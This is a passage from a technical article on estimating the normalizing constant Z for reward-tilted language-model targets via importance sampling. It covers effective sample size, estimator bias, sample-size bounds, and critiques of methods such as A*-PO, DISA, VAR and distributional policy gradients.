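As prompts get harder, the CV² of the weights first rises and then falls. At β = 5, it is 0.97 for a pass rate of 50%, 27.3 for 2%, and 16.5 for 0.1%. The hardest of these prompts has a lower CV² than the running example because its target hardly differs from the reference model. The maximum at a given β is sinh²(β/2), at a pass rate of 1/(1 + e^β). For β = 5, the maximum is 36.6, at a pass rate of 0.7%. The same formula gives an upper bound for any reward that stays between 0 and 1, so the bound can be computed before sampling any responses. At β = 10,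 it is about 5,500.

### The spread of the reward

A learned reward model gives graded scores with no fixed range. Suppose that on one prompt the rewards of the reference model's responses follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. The weights are e^(βr), and the standard formula for the average of an exponentiated normal variable gives

E[w] = exp(βm + β²σ²/2) and E[w²] = exp(2βm + 2β²σ²).

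Dividing E[w²] by E[w]² and subtracting 1 leaves

CV² = exp(β²σ²) − 1.

The mean reward has dropped out. Only the product βσ matters, which is the standard deviation of the log-weights.

| βσ | CV² | ESS fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 37% |
| 2 | 54 | 1.8% |
| 3 | 8,100 | 0.01% |

When βσ = 2, a group of 64 responses already has an effective size of about 1. Here σ is the spread among responses to one prompt. The spread across a whole dataset also includes differences between prompts, which do not affect the weights within a prompt. A few dozen reference responses per prompt are enough to estimate σ roughly, so this check takes little compute.

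The formula relies on the reward being normal far into its upper tail. Under the target, rewards are also normal, with the mean shifted up by βσ standard deviations, but the second moment of the weights comes from rewards around 2βσ standard deviations above the original mean. At βσ = 3, the reference model produces rewards that high, six standard deviations above its mean, in about one response in a billion. Rewards from a real reward model are unlikely to follow a normal curve that far, and no training run would sample the region. So at large βσ the table shows that the weights are unusable, but the exact CV² means little.

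### The length of the response

When the reference model is the proposal, its probability cancels from the weight and leaves e^(βr). Two responses with the same reward then have the same weight, however long they are. Any other proposal, including the policy during training, adds a sum over tokens:

log w = β r(x,y) + Σ_t log[π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) / q(y_t | x, y_<t)].

Suppose the reward is constant and the terms of the sum are independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The two models typically differ by about 10% in the probability they give a token. Over 1,000 tokens, the variances add up to 1,000 · 0.1² = 10. The sum is close to normal, so the formula for normal log-weights gives CV² = e^10 − 1, or about 22,000. For 100 tokens, the variance is 1 and CV² is about 1.7.

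Agapiou and colleagues give the general rule that the ρ values of independent factors multiply. A single token here has ρ = 1.01, or an ESS fraction of 99%, so a response of 1,000 such tokens has an ESS fraction of one in 22,000. *VESPO* (2026) also describes a variance that grows exponentially with length, and *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* calls the gradient with whole-response ratios usually intractable for this reason. GSPO addresses this problem by replacing the product of the token ratios with their geometric mean. *VESPO* criticizes this approach because two responses with the same per-token statistics but different lengths then receive the same weight, although their true weights differ.

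Tokens in real text are not independent, and the dependence can matter more than the length. A correlation of just 0.01 between every pair of the 1,000 log ratios would raise the total variance from 10 to 110. But if the two models disagreed on only 50 of the tokens, the total variance would be 0.5 and CV² about 0.65. Agapiou and colleagues make a similar point about high-dimensional problems in general, where extra dimensions require few additional samples if their influence fades.

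The ratio between the model being trained and the program that generates its data has been measured, but only for staleness and engine mismatch, without the reward. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) trained small Qwen3 models on an arithmetic puzzle. When the generating program stored the model's weights in a low-precision format, the log ratio was about 0.02 nats per token (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm) and 8.9 nats over a long response. A ratio must average 1, so a normal log ratio with variance v has mean −v/2, and the ESS fraction is e^(−v). If the whole-response log ratio were normal with mean −8.9, the fraction would be e^(−17.8), or about one in 50 million. Training with token-level corrections still stayed close to training on fresh samples. The large total is a problem for methods that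 use the whole-response ratio as a weight.

Li and colleagues also tested the normal formula on single tokens. In one run, they kept the generating model at its initial parameters while training continued. The ESS fraction fell below one half at step 11, when the mean log ratio was −0.15. The formula gives 74% at that mean and predicted that the fraction would fall below one half only at step 14. The actual ESS was lower because a few tokens had very large ratios. The formula can therefore overestimate the ESS as well as underestimate it, depending on the tail.

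### Sample size from the KL divergence

The variance often overstates the number of samples needed. For the normal rewards with βσ = 3, the variance formula gives 8,100 samples even for a relative error of 100%. But half of Z comes from responses more than three standard deviations above the mean, and about one reference response in 740 lies there. A batch much smaller than 740 will therefore usually miss half of Z or more, while a batch several times larger than 740 will usually capture most of it. The variance formula gives a higher number because the variance also includes weights so rare that they hardly ever affect an actual estimate.

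Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that the right scale in such cases is exp(KL(p‖q)). Their theorem has a condition, which is that log(p/q), evaluated on draws from the target, stays close to its mean. That mean is the KL divergence. If n = exp(KL + t) for some t ≥ 0, the average relative error satisfies

E|Ẑ/Z − 1| ≤ e^(−t/4) + 2 √Pr_p(log(p/q) > KL + t/2).

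If instead n = exp(KL − t), then for any δ between 0 and 1,

Pr(Ẑ ≥ (1 − δ)Z) ≤ e^(−t/2) + Pr_p(log(p/q) ≤ KL − t/2) / (1 − δ).

Both bounds become small once t exceeds the typical fluctuation of the log ratio. The estimate is therefore probably too low below the threshold, which we could not conclude from a large variance alone.

In their simplest example, the proposal is 100 flips of a fair coin and the target is 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The second moment ρ is 1.16^100, or about 2.8 million, while exp(KL) is about 3,700. The log ratio fluctuates by about 3.9 around its mean of 8.2, so the threshold is not yet sharp. As the number of flips grows, the mean grows in proportion to it but the fluctuation grows only as its square root, so the threshold becomes sharper relative to the mean. Long responses with nearly independent token ratios resemble this case. For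 the 1,000-token example above, KL is 5 and exp(KL) is 148, while CV² is 22,000.

For a target of the exponential form, with the reference model as proposal, the divergence is

KL(p‖π_ref) = β E_p[r] − log Z.

In the running example this is 5 · 0.752 − 1.37 = 2.39 nats, and exp(2.39) is about 11. But a sample of 11 responses has an 80% chance of containing no correct one. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its condition fails here. On draws from the target, the log ratio is 3.63 with probability 75% and −1.37 with probability 25%. Its standard deviation is 2.16, nearly as large as its mean. Values one standard deviation below and above the mean give predicted sample sizes of about 1 and 94.

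The explicit bound is also loose. For n below 130 in this example, it exceeds 2, the largest value the average relative error can take. It guarantees an average error of 10% only at about 110,000 samples, while 2,700 are enough by the variance formula. Chatterjee and Diaconis say they did not try to find the best constants. They also concede that computing the divergence requires knowledge of the target that is usually unavailable.

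Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) sharpen the condition in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*. They show that, over a sequence of increasingly hard problems, the relative error vanishes exactly when p/q, at a draw from the target, becomes negligible compared with n. They prove this for estimates of small probabilities, but the proof requires only that the ratios average 1, so the result also applies to Z. In the running example, three quarters of target draws have a ratio of 37.6, so n must be large compared with 37.6, and 11 samples are too few. The theorem describes a limit, so it does not give the error at a particular n.

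Even when the log ratio is the same for every draw from the target, exp(KL) is only a rough estimate of how many samples are needed. For example, if 2% of reference responses are correct, every draw from the correct-only target has a ratio of 1/0.02 = 50, so KL is exactly log 50 and the estimate is 50 samples. But 50 reference responses contain no correct one 36% of the time.

### Bounds that hold for every target

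*Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence* (Block and Shetty, 2026) gives matching upper and lower bounds on the number of samples needed when nothing is known about the target except a limit on its f-divergence from the proposal. An f-divergence is the average under q of f(p/q) for some convex function f. The KL and chi-squared divergences are examples.

Their analysis starts from coverage, Cov_M, the probability under the target of responses with p/q ≥ M. Low coverage at a moderate M means that the target keeps little probability where the proposal rarely goes. (The name is confusing, since a small value is the good case.) Integrated coverage is the area under this curve from 0 to M:

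ICov_M = ∫₀^M Cov_t dt.

If M is large enough that ICov_M / M is at most ε/4, then on the order of (M/ε) log(1/δ) samples are enough to estimate Z within a factor of 1 ± ε with failure probability δ. The estimator splits the samples into groups, averages each group, and takes the median of the averages. The lower bound shows that for some family of targets, no estimator can do better than this order.

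In the running example, the coverage is 1 up to a ratio of 0.25, 0.752 from there to 37.6, and zero beyond. The area under the coverage curve is 28.3, which equals ρ, as it does for any target. Ignoring constants, the required number of samples is ρ/ε², essentially the same as the variance formula gives.

The bounds in terms of divergences depend on how fast f grows:

- With a bounded chi-squared divergence, a sample of order χ²/ε² suffices.
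- With only a bounded KL divergence, the requirement is of order exp(c·KL/ε)/ε, where c is an unspecified constant.
- With only a bounded total variation distance, no finite sample guarantees an accurate estimate for every target.

The KL bound on the number of samples is far larger than exp(KL), and a simple construction shows where the 1/ε in its exponent comes from. Let the target put a fraction ε of its probability on responses whose target-to-proposal probability ratio is M. These responses contribute about ε log M to the divergence, so M can be as large as about exp(KL/ε). The proposal produces such a response with probability ε/M, so detecting that part of Z takes about M/ε samples. The condition of Chatterjee and Diaconis rules out such targets because it requires most of the target's probability to be on responses with a log ratio near the mean.

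In the running example, the target has a KL divergence of 2.39 and needs about 2,700 samples for 10% accuracy. The worst target with the same KL divergence could need about 2 × 10^11, taking c = 1. A KL value in a training log is therefore weak evidence about the weights unless we also know something about their distribution. For a 0/1 verifier, the pass rate provides this information.

Block and Shetty also consider a one-sided estimate that is unlikely to be much too low but may be up to M times too high. It uses a high quantile of the weights instead of their average, and M needs to satisfy only Cov_M ≲ ε. In the running example, any percentile above the 98th gives an estimate of 148.4, which is 37.6 times the true Z and overestimates log Z by 3.6.

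### Estimating Z compared with sampling from the target

Sampling from p takes fewer samples than estimating Z. Block and Shetty show that M · log(1/ε) proposal samples, up to a constant, are enough to produce one response whose distribution is within ε of the target in total variation, where M again satisfies Cov_M ≲ ε. This number depends on the coverage curve at a single point, whereas the number needed to estimate Z depends on the whole curve and always scales at least as 1/ε² because of averaging.

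In the running example, rejection sampling gives an exact version of this. It draws responses from the reference model, accepts every correct one, and accepts each wrong one with probability e^(−5). The accepted responses follow the target exactly, and the procedure never uses Z. It accepts 2.66% of responses, or one in 37.6, so the chance of accepting none in 87 draws is about 10%.

| Goal in the running example | Responses from the reference model |
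|---|---|
| exp(KL), the scale for a concentrated log ratio | 11 |
| One exact draw from the target, on average | 38 |
| A 95% chance of at least one correct response | 149 |
| Relative standard deviation of 10% in Ẑ | 2,700 |
| Average error of 10%, by the explicit bound of Chatterjee and Diaconis | 110,000 |
| 10% accuracy for every target with the same KL (Block and Shetty, c = 1) | 2 × 10^11 |

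The advantage of sampling is smaller in training than it appears in the table, because a gradient needs many draws from the target and each draw takes 38 reference responses on average. A hundred draws take about 3,800 responses, more than the 2,700 needed to estimate Z to within 10%. Both tasks need fewer responses if the proposal moves closer to the target.

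## Estimating the constant for each prompt

To estimate Z(x), draw N responses to the prompt from the proposal q and compute the log weight of each,

ℓ_i = log π_ref(y_i|x) + β r(x,y_i) − log q(y_i|x).

Then combine them:

log Ẑ(x) = m + log Σ_i exp(ℓ_i − m) − log N,

where m is the largest ℓ_i. This way of summing goes by the name log-sum-exp. Taking out m and adding it back does not change the result, but it keeps the numbers within the computer's range. A response of a few hundred tokens often has a probability below e^−103, roughly the smallest positive number in the common 32-bit format. A program that exponentiated the log-probabilities first could end up dividing zero by zero.

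In the running example, with the reference model as the proposal, the log weight is 5 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. If one of eight sampled responses is correct, then m = 5 and the sum is 1 + 7e^−5 = 1.05, so log Ẑ = 5 + 0.05 − 2.08 = 2.97. If all eight are wrong, log Ẑ = 0. The true value of log Z is 1.37.

### Three estimators

The average weight Ẑ is an unbiased estimate of Z, but trajectory balance uses log Z, and log Ẑ is biased. The logarithm flattens as its input grows, so an overestimate of Z raises the logarithm by less than an equally large underestimate lowers it. Wang and colleagues expand the logarithm to second order and find that log Ẑ is too low on average by about CV²(w)/(2N).

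A simpler estimator averages the log weights without exponentiating them. Its expected value is E_q[log w] for every N, so more samples reduce its noise but not its bias. Grosse (2013), in *Unbiased estimators of partition functions are basically lower bounds*, gives the exact bias of a single log weight as KL(q‖p), which is 1.27 in the running example.

| Estimator | Average with N = 8 | Average with N = 100 | True value |
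|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of w | 3.95 | 3.95 | 3.95 |
| Logarithm of the mean of w | 0.45 | 1.21 | 1.37 |
| Mean of log w | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.37 |

For eight responses, the formula CV²/(2N) gives a bias of 27.3/16 = 1.71, nearly twice the actual 0.92. That would put the average of log Ẑ at −0.33, which is impossible because every weight in the example is at least 1. The formula replaces the logarithm with a parabola that matches it near Z = 3.95. A batch with one correct response gives Ẑ = 19.4, where the parabola has turned downward and equals −2.4, while the logarithm is 2.97. Large overestimates therefore lower the average that the formula predicts, when they should raise it. With 100 responses, Ẑ is usually closer to Z, and the formula gives 0.14 against an actual bias of 0.16.

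Grosse gives an example in which the formula fails. The proposal is a standard normal distribution, and the target mixes 99.9% of the same distribution with 0.1% of a wider one. The weights have infinite variance, so the formula gives an infinite bias. Yet the logarithm of a single weight underestimates the log of the constant by at most 0.001 on average.

Noise matters as well as bias. With eight responses in the running example, log Ẑ has a root-mean-square error of 1.42. The mean of log w has a slightly lower error, 1.30, because it hardly varies. With 100 responses, the errors are 0.62 for log Ẑ and 1.28 for the mean of log w, and only the error of log Ẑ keeps falling as N grows.

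A forward KL loss divides by Z, and 1/Ẑ is a biased estimate of 1/Z. For this prompt, 1/Z is 0.25, but 1/Ẑ averages 0.86 over batches of eight. If we estimate Ẑ from one batch and the gradient from another, the gradient is on average 3.4 times too large.

### Why most estimates are too low

Markov's inequality limits how often Ẑ can be far too high. If a quantity is never negative, the chance that it reaches a times its average is at most 1/a, since otherwise those cases alone would push the average above its actual value. Setting a = e^b for Ẑ gives

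Pr(log Ẑ ≥ log Z + b) ≤ e^(−b).

The probability of overestimating log Z by 3 or more is therefore at most 5%, for any proposal and any number of samples. In the running example with N = 8, a batch with at least one correct response overestimates log Z by 1.59 or more. This happens 15% of the time, within the inequality's limit of 20%. There is no such limit on underestimates, so Grosse recommends treating an unbiased estimate of Z as a lower bound.

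The inequality also helps when two batches for the same prompt disagree. Suppose their values of log Ẑ differ by 10. If the lower value were within 5 of the true log Z, the higher one would have to be at least 5 too high. The probability that either batch is that much too high is below 2%, so the lower value is almost certainly off by more than 5.

### One constant per context, pooled over steps

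*Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) extends distributional policy gradients, a forward-KL method, to conditional language models and tests it on translation, summarization and code generation. Each context c, such as a document to summarize, has its own constant Z_c. The responses that the policy generates for a context can be used to estimate both the gradient for that context and Z_c, which is estimated as the average of P/π_θ over those responses. Responses to other contexts can't be included in that average, so each estimate of Z_c uses few samples.

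Training usually returns to the same context several times, and each visit gives an unbiased estimate Ẑ of the same constant. A running average can combine these estimates. It should average Ẑ and take the logarithm at the end, because log Ẑ from a small batch is biased and averaging would not remove that bias.

Later visits can also give more accurate estimates. If the policy in the running example has reached 30% accuracy without changing the relative probabilities among correct responses or among wrong ones, CV² is about 1, compared with 27.3 for the reference model. Eight responses then give a relative error of 35% instead of 185%. A good running average gives such visits more weight.

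Pooling requires the reward, β and the reference model to stay fixed. OAPL, the method in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026), periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy. This changes every prompt's constant, so OAPL then discards all stored responses and starts estimating again.

### Dividing by the sum of the weights

Using the same responses to estimate both the gradient and the constant cancels N and gives each response the weight w_i / Σ_j w_j. These self-normalized weights sum to 1. They lower the variance but introduce bias.

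Suppose we estimate the target's share of correct responses, which is 75%, from eight reference responses. If Z is known exactly, each correct response adds 37.6/8, or 470 percentage points, to the estimate. The estimate is right on average, but its standard deviation is 186 points. With self-normalized weights, a batch with one correct response gives 95% and a batch with none gives 0%. The standard deviation falls to 34 points, but the average estimate is only 14%, because no estimate can exceed 100% and the rare batches with a correct response can't make up for the batches with none. The root-mean-square error still drops from 186 points to 70.

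The gradient is therefore biased too. On the first step, the one-parameter policy's average gradient toward correct answers is 0.12 instead of 0.73. When all eight responses in a batch are wrong, each gets a weight of 1/8, so the policy is trained to imitate them. With a single response, the weight is always 1 and the reward has no effect. The bias shrinks roughly as 1/N, but only once most batches contain correct responses.

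Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Simplify RLHF as Reward-Weighted SFT*, apply the idea to stored data with one response per prompt. Their method, VAR, gives response y_i the weight

P(y_i|x_i) / Σ_j P(y_j|x_i),

where the sum runs over all B responses in the batch, including those written for other prompts. The derivation assumes that each response had a sampling probability of 1/B. Real responses have far smaller probabilities, so the sum is the contribution of B particular texts to Z(x_i), which is usually a minute fraction of the whole.

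Taken literally, the formula also gives the reward little influence on the weight. The reference model usually assigns a much lower probability to a response written for another prompt than to the response written for this one, so the denominator is nearly equal to the numerator and the weight is close to 1. But if the other response is much shorter, it can be more probable despite being irrelevant, and the weight then falls toward 0.

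A 7-billion-parameter model trained with VAR averaged 68.4 on four benchmarks, compared with 57.4 for DPO. Batches of 2, 4 and 8 gave averages of 67.5, 68.3 and 68.4. Du and colleagues interpret this as robustness, but a normalizer that barely affects the weights would produce the same pattern. The benchmark comparison does not include a model trained by ordinary fine-tuning on the same highly rated responses, so the benefit of the weights is unclear.

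### Estimating from the reference model before training

Z does not depend on θ, so a method can also estimate it for every prompt before training begins. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Brantley, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this with the reference model as the proposal. In the first stage of its method, A*-PO, the reference model writes eight responses to each prompt, and the rewards of these responses give the estimate V̂ = (1/β) log Ẑ. The second stage minimizes the trajectory balance loss on one new response per prompt, with βV̂ in place of log Z.

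In the convention used here, the first stage has β = 2 and the second has β = 1,000. For the running example, the exact first-stage value is V = 0.06, while the value for β = 1,000 is 0.996. The second stage uses the first-stage value and multiplies it by 1,000, so its log Z is too low by about 936.

A*-PO can tolerate a wrong constant because its responses are fresh, or nearly so, and the constant then acts as a baseline. With V = 0.06, a correct response has an advantage of 0.94 and a wrong one −0.06, much as in an ordinary policy gradient. With V = 0.996, the advantages would be 0.004 and −0.996, so nearly all of the signal would come from discouraging wrong answers. A*-PO is therefore poor evidence that eight samples can estimate the constant of a sharply tilted target.

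The small first-stage β also makes the estimation easy. In the running example, log Ẑ estimated from eight responses has an average bias of only 0.03 at β = 2, compared with 0.92 at β = 5. Brantley and colleagues varied the number of responses from 1 to 32 and found that accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, leveled off at about eight. Accuracy improved steadily as they raised the first-stage β from 0 to 8. They suggest that an even larger β could make V̂ too high for the policy to reach.

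Their performance guarantee depends on the sample size through a term proportional to

(min(e^β − 1, 1/s)² / N)^(1/4),

where s is the lowest pass rate of the reference model on any prompt. The minimum stops growing once e^β exceeds about 1/s, in line with the way CV² levels off for a 0/1 reward. The fourth root makes the guarantee improve slowly: reducing the term by a factor of ten takes 10,000 times as many samples.

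The main practical gain from A*-PO is speed. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on MATH with A*-PO scored 76.2 on MATH-500, against 73.2 with GRPO, 74.4 with PPO and 74.6 with REBEL. Training took 11 hours with A*-PO, including the first stage, and 20 with GRPO. GRPO had only two responses per prompt in this comparison, a small group for a method that uses the group as its baseline. In a test with long responses, A*-PO matched PPO's average accuracy in little more than half the time, but it solved fewer problems within 32 attempts (50.8% against 55.0%).

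The first stage can also filter prompts. Removing every prompt for which all eight responses were wrong cut training time by 28% without lowering MATH-500 accuracy. But this filter has an 85% chance of removing a prompt with a 2% pass rate, even though the target would raise accuracy on that prompt to 75%.

OAPL uses the same estimator, without any staleness ratio, on responses that can be up to 400 updates old. With responses this old, an error in the constant no longer averages out as a baseline would. However, missing the correct responses does less harm because the same group is used both to estimate the constant and to train the policy. If every response in the group is wrong, log Ẑ = 0, so every residual is zero at the start and the policy does not move. Ritter and colleagues report that OAPL outperforms GRPO on three mathematics competitions, but the comparison changes the whole loss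 and does not test the estimator separately.

### A stronger model as proposal

On hard prompts the reference model rarely writes a correct response, so Wang and colleagues sample from a much larger model. In the first stage of their method, DISA, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters writes eight responses to each of about 17,000 mathematics problems. About 120,000 of these responses, or nearly nine in ten, were correct. DISA applies log-sum-exp to the log weights for each prompt to get one estimate of log Z.

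In the second stage, a two-layer neural network with a hidden width of 64 learns to predict the estimate from a numerical representation of the prompt. This is meant to smooth out sampling noise, on the assumption that similar prompts have similar constants. Wang and colleagues then freeze the network and use its prediction as log Z in trajectory balance training, with eight responses per prompt from the policy and β = 15. FlowRL trains with the same kind of loss but learns log Z together with the policy.

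The average accuracies on six mathematics benchmarks were as follows.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 23.4 | 29.7 |
| GRPO | 32.8 | 49.4 |
| GSPO | 29.3 | 62.7 |
| FlowRL | 33.2 | 64.8 |
| DISA | 33.5 | 65.5 |

DISA's lead over FlowRL is 0.3 points on one model and 0.7 on the other. The table gives no error bars, and a second table in the same paper lists DISA at 61.3 on Qwen3-4B-Base instead of 65.5. The paper doesn't explain this 4.2-point discrepancy, which is six times the larger lead. On programming problems, all four methods were within one point of each other on Qwen3-4B-Base when each had a single attempt.

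The offline stage seems to offer more than extra training data. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the two models directly on the large model's correct responses, the models averaged 27.8 and 47.5, well below DISA's results. However, this baseline used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, so it differed from DISA in training method as well as objective.

DISA also kept more variety than FlowRL or GRPO. A language model judge rated the diversity of solutions from 1 to 5, giving DISA 3.72, FlowRL 3.40, GRPO 3.02 and the untrained model 3.90. The judge's instructions define each score by counts out of 16 attempts, but the judge was given only eight, so the scores are better for ranking the methods than for measuring variety.

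### How many of the eight samples count

When the proposal is a different model, the spread of the log weights grows with response length. If each token's log ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, the total over 2,500 tokens has a standard deviation of 10. Among eight responses, the largest log weight then exceeds the second largest by 5.7 on average, a factor of about 300 in the weights. The effective sample size is barely above 1, even if all eight responses are correct.

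Differences in length make this worse. Under the same assumptions, the logarithm of the ratio must average about −0.02 per token for the ratio itself to average 1. A response that is 1,000 tokens shorter than another therefore has a log weight about 20 higher on average, which is more than the 15 that a correct answer adds at β = 15, so the shortest response would often determine the estimate.

Wang and colleagues do not report effective sample sizes, but they do report that the network's validation error, the mean squared difference between its predictions and the estimates, fell to about 0.005. The network sees only the prompt and cannot predict sampling noise, so the noise in held-out estimates would need a variance below 0.005. With eight samples, this requires an effective sample size of at least 7.7, which is hard to believe if the weights between a 4-billion-parameter and a 235-billion-parameter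 model were unmodified.

Reward normalization makes the constant even harder to estimate. The implementation subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If seven of eight responses are correct, each correct one has a normalized reward of 0.38. At β = 15, ignoring the model ratios, the rewards then contribute about 5.5 to the estimate. If all eight are correct, every normalized reward is 0 and the rewards contribute nothing, so a change in one response can shift the estimate by about 5.5. The validation error probably refers to rescaled estimates or to ratios divided by the response length. The average of length-normalized ratios is not Z, and an error measured on another scale does not show how accurate the constants are.

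The choice of eight samples rests on a separate test with about 500 prompts. Wang and colleagues drew 32 responses per prompt, treated the estimate from all 32 as the truth, and compared it with estimates from smaller subsets. The variance fell by about 75% between subsets of two and subsets of eight. Quadrupling the sample size reduces the variance of any average by that much, so the drop does not show that eight samples are enough. The estimate from all 32 responses would also be wrong if they all missed an important part of the target.

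### A weaker proposal and a larger β

Replacing the 235-billion-parameter proposal with a 4-billion-parameter one lowered DISA's average score across six benchmarks on Qwen3-4B-Base from 65.5 to 37.1. The model trained with the smaller proposal did worse than the untrained model on two of the six. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to noisier estimates of log Z, but the network's validation error was about equally low with both proposals, and noisier held-out estimates should have raised that error.

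A consistent bias fits these facts better. If the smaller proposal rarely produces certain correct responses, its estimates will be consistently too low, and a network can easily learn to predict those low values. The size of the drop is still surprising, because an error that depends only on the prompt does not change the expected gradient on fresh samples, and GRPO, which uses no such constant, reached 49.4. A bad constant can do this much damage only through gradient noise or updates on stale responses, and the experiment does not separate the two.

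A test of β on programming problems with Qwen2.5-7B gave the following averages.

| β | Solved with one attempt | Solved within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30.9% | 39.9% |
| 15 | 31.8% | 45.3% |
| 20 | 13.8% | 28.3% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse at β = 20 to a sharp rise in CV². This is doubtful for a 0/1 reward, because CV² levels off at large β. The error from a batch with no correct response keeps growing with β, but too gradually to explain a collapse between β = 15 and β = 20.

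### Temperature and top-p sampling

The large model generated its responses at temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.95. A temperature of 0.6 raises each token probability to the power 1/0.6 and renormalizes, which favors likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until they hold 95% of the probability and drops the rest. Both settings change the distribution the responses come from, so the importance weight has to divide by the probability under the changed distribution. Wang and colleagues recomputed the log-probabilities with each model afterwards but do not specify whether they accounted for temperature and top-p.

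Ignoring sampling settings such as temperature distorts the weights. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20%. Sampling at temperature 0.6 changes these to 91% and 9%. Over 100 such choices, the log-probability of a sampled response is on average 4.5 higher under the altered distribution than under the original. Dividing by the original probability therefore makes the log weight too high by 4.5 on average.

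Using the altered probabilities would correct the weights, but some responses would still be missing. Top-p sampling never generates a response that contains a dropped token, so the proposal doesn't cover the whole target. If the dropped tokens have 1% of the reference model's probability at each step, the remaining 1,000-token responses have 0.99^1000, or about e^−10, of the original probability. An estimate that covers only these responses could be too low by about 10 on the log scale. Brantley and colleagues avoid both problems by generating training responses at temperature 1 with top-p set to 1, which leaves the model's distribution unchanged.

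## Baselines for weighted gradients

An estimate of Z(x) can also reduce the noise in the forward-KL gradient. This gradient averages w · ∇log π_θ over the sampled responses, and it stays noisy even when training has succeeded. If the policy equals the target and generates its own samples, every weight is P/π_θ = P/p = Z. The expected gradient is Z times the mean score, which is zero, but each response still contributes Z times its own score. (The factor 1/Z rescales everything for a given prompt equally, so the calculations below leave it out.)

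In the running example, the one-parameter policy reaches the target at 75% accuracy. A correct response then contributes 3.95 · 0.25 = 0.98 to the gradient, and a wrong one contributes −2.97. These contributions cancel over many responses, but their average over a batch of eight has a standard deviation of 0.60, about a fifth of the gradient of 2.9 on the first training step. The policy therefore keeps moving randomly around the target.

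### Subtracting Z

Korbak and colleagues remove this noise by subtracting Z from each weight. Because the mean score is zero, the expected gradient doesn't change:

E_πθ[(w − Z) · ∇log π_θ] = E_πθ[w · ∇log π_θ].

Using Z as the baseline follows the usual practice in reinforcement learning, where the baseline is the policy's average reward. Here the weight replaces the reward, and its average is Z.

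If the responses come from another distribution q, subtracting Z adds a bias, because the mean score under q is generally not zero. Suppose the policy in the running example has reached the target but the samples still come from the reference model. The true gradient is zero, but with Z subtracted the average update raises accuracy with a push of 2.9, as strong as on the first step. Korbak and colleagues instead subtract Z · π_θ/q, which is Z times the staleness ratio when q is an older policy. Its contribution averages to zero for any q that covers the policy:

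E_q[Z · (π_θ/q) · ∇log π_θ] = Z Σ_y π_θ(y|x) · ∇log π_θ(y|x) = 0.

The number that multiplies the score is now

w − Z · π_θ/q = Z · (p − π_θ)/q.

When the policy equals the target, this multiplier is zero for every response, so the gradient has zero variance even if q is a poor proposal. With q = π_θ, the formula reduces to w − Z.

Off-policy, the baseline can also add noise. Suppose a policy has drifted from the reference model in ways unrelated to the reward, and log(π_θ/π_ref) has a variance of 10 over a long response. If the reference model is the proposal q, the mean square of π_θ/q is about 22,000, compared with 28.3 for p/q. Subtracting the baseline would therefore make the multiplier far more variable than the weights alone.

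### Responses with less than average weight

Without a baseline, every multiplier is positive, so each update raises the log-probability of every sampled response, including the wrong ones. With Z subtracted as a baseline, the update lowers the log-probability of any sampled response whose weight is below average, meaning it is more probable under the policy than under the target.

At the start of the running example, the baseline lowers the multiplier of a correct response from 148.4 to 144.5 and that of a wrong response from 1 to −2.95. This reverses the direction of most updates. In the 85% of batches where all eight responses are wrong, the one-parameter policy's gradient is −0.02 without the baseline and +0.06 with it. Both are tiny compared with the true value of 2.9, but only the second would raise accuracy.

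The one-parameter policy makes this look better than it is, because lowering the probability of its wrong answers must raise the probability of its correct ones. A language model that lowers the probability of eight wrong responses can move that probability to other wrong responses, since the batch contains no information about what a correct response looks like.

### Little help at the start

Subtracting the mean from a set of numbers lowers their mean square by the square of the mean. At the start of the running example, the mean square of the weights falls only from 441.5 to 425.9, because nearly all of it comes from the rare correct responses, whose weights stay large after the subtraction. The share removed is Z² / E[w²] = 1/(1 + CV²), which is also the ESS fraction of the weights. A baseline therefore removes the largest share when the weights are already nearly equal.

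The benefit grows as the policy improves. The table assumes that the policy generates its own samples and that training has multiplied the probabilities of all correct responses by one factor and those of all wrong responses by another.

| Accuracy of the policy | Mean of w² | Mean of (w − Z)² | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 441.5 | 425.9 | 3.5% |
| 10% | 89.2 | 73.6 | 17% |
| 30% | 30.7 | 15.2 | 51% |
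| 50% | 19.5 | 4.0 | 80% |
| 70% | 15.8 | 0.2 | 99% |
| 75% (the target) | 15.6 | 0 | 100% |

Most of the fall in the second column happens because the policy becomes a better proposal, not because of the baseline. So when a method rarely samples a correct response at the start, a better proposal helps more than a baseline does.

### The 2022 experiments

Korbak and colleagues trained GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) with and without the baseline on ten text-generation tasks, using texts of 40 tokens. Six tasks required every text to have some property, such as containing the word "amazing" or expressing positive sentiment. Two required a certain proportion of texts to have a property, such as half of them mentioning a woman, and two combined both kinds of requirement. In both conditions, the training program updated the proposal as the policy improved, a technique covered in the next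 section.

The satisfaction score measures how well the model met the requirement, and the divergence is KL(p‖π_θ).

| Task | Satisfaction, without → with | Divergence, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Word "amazing" | 0.65 → 0.69 | 2.57 → 2.10 |
| Word "WikiLeaks" | 0.75 → 0.77 | 3.22 → 2.21 |
| Science words | 0.52 → 0.54 | 2.27 → 1.78 |
| Politics words | 0.58 → 0.49 | 2.70 → 2.01 |
| Positive sentiment | 0.59 → 0.60 | 1.68 → 1.67 |
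| Negative sentiment | 0.52 → 0.51 | 1.72 → 1.66 |
| Half mention a woman | 0.80 → 0.81 | 0.74 → 0.33 |
| Four topics, 25% each | 0.92 → 0.95 | 0.53 → 0.30 |
| Combined, sports | 0.87 → 0.85 | 0.24 → 0.87 |
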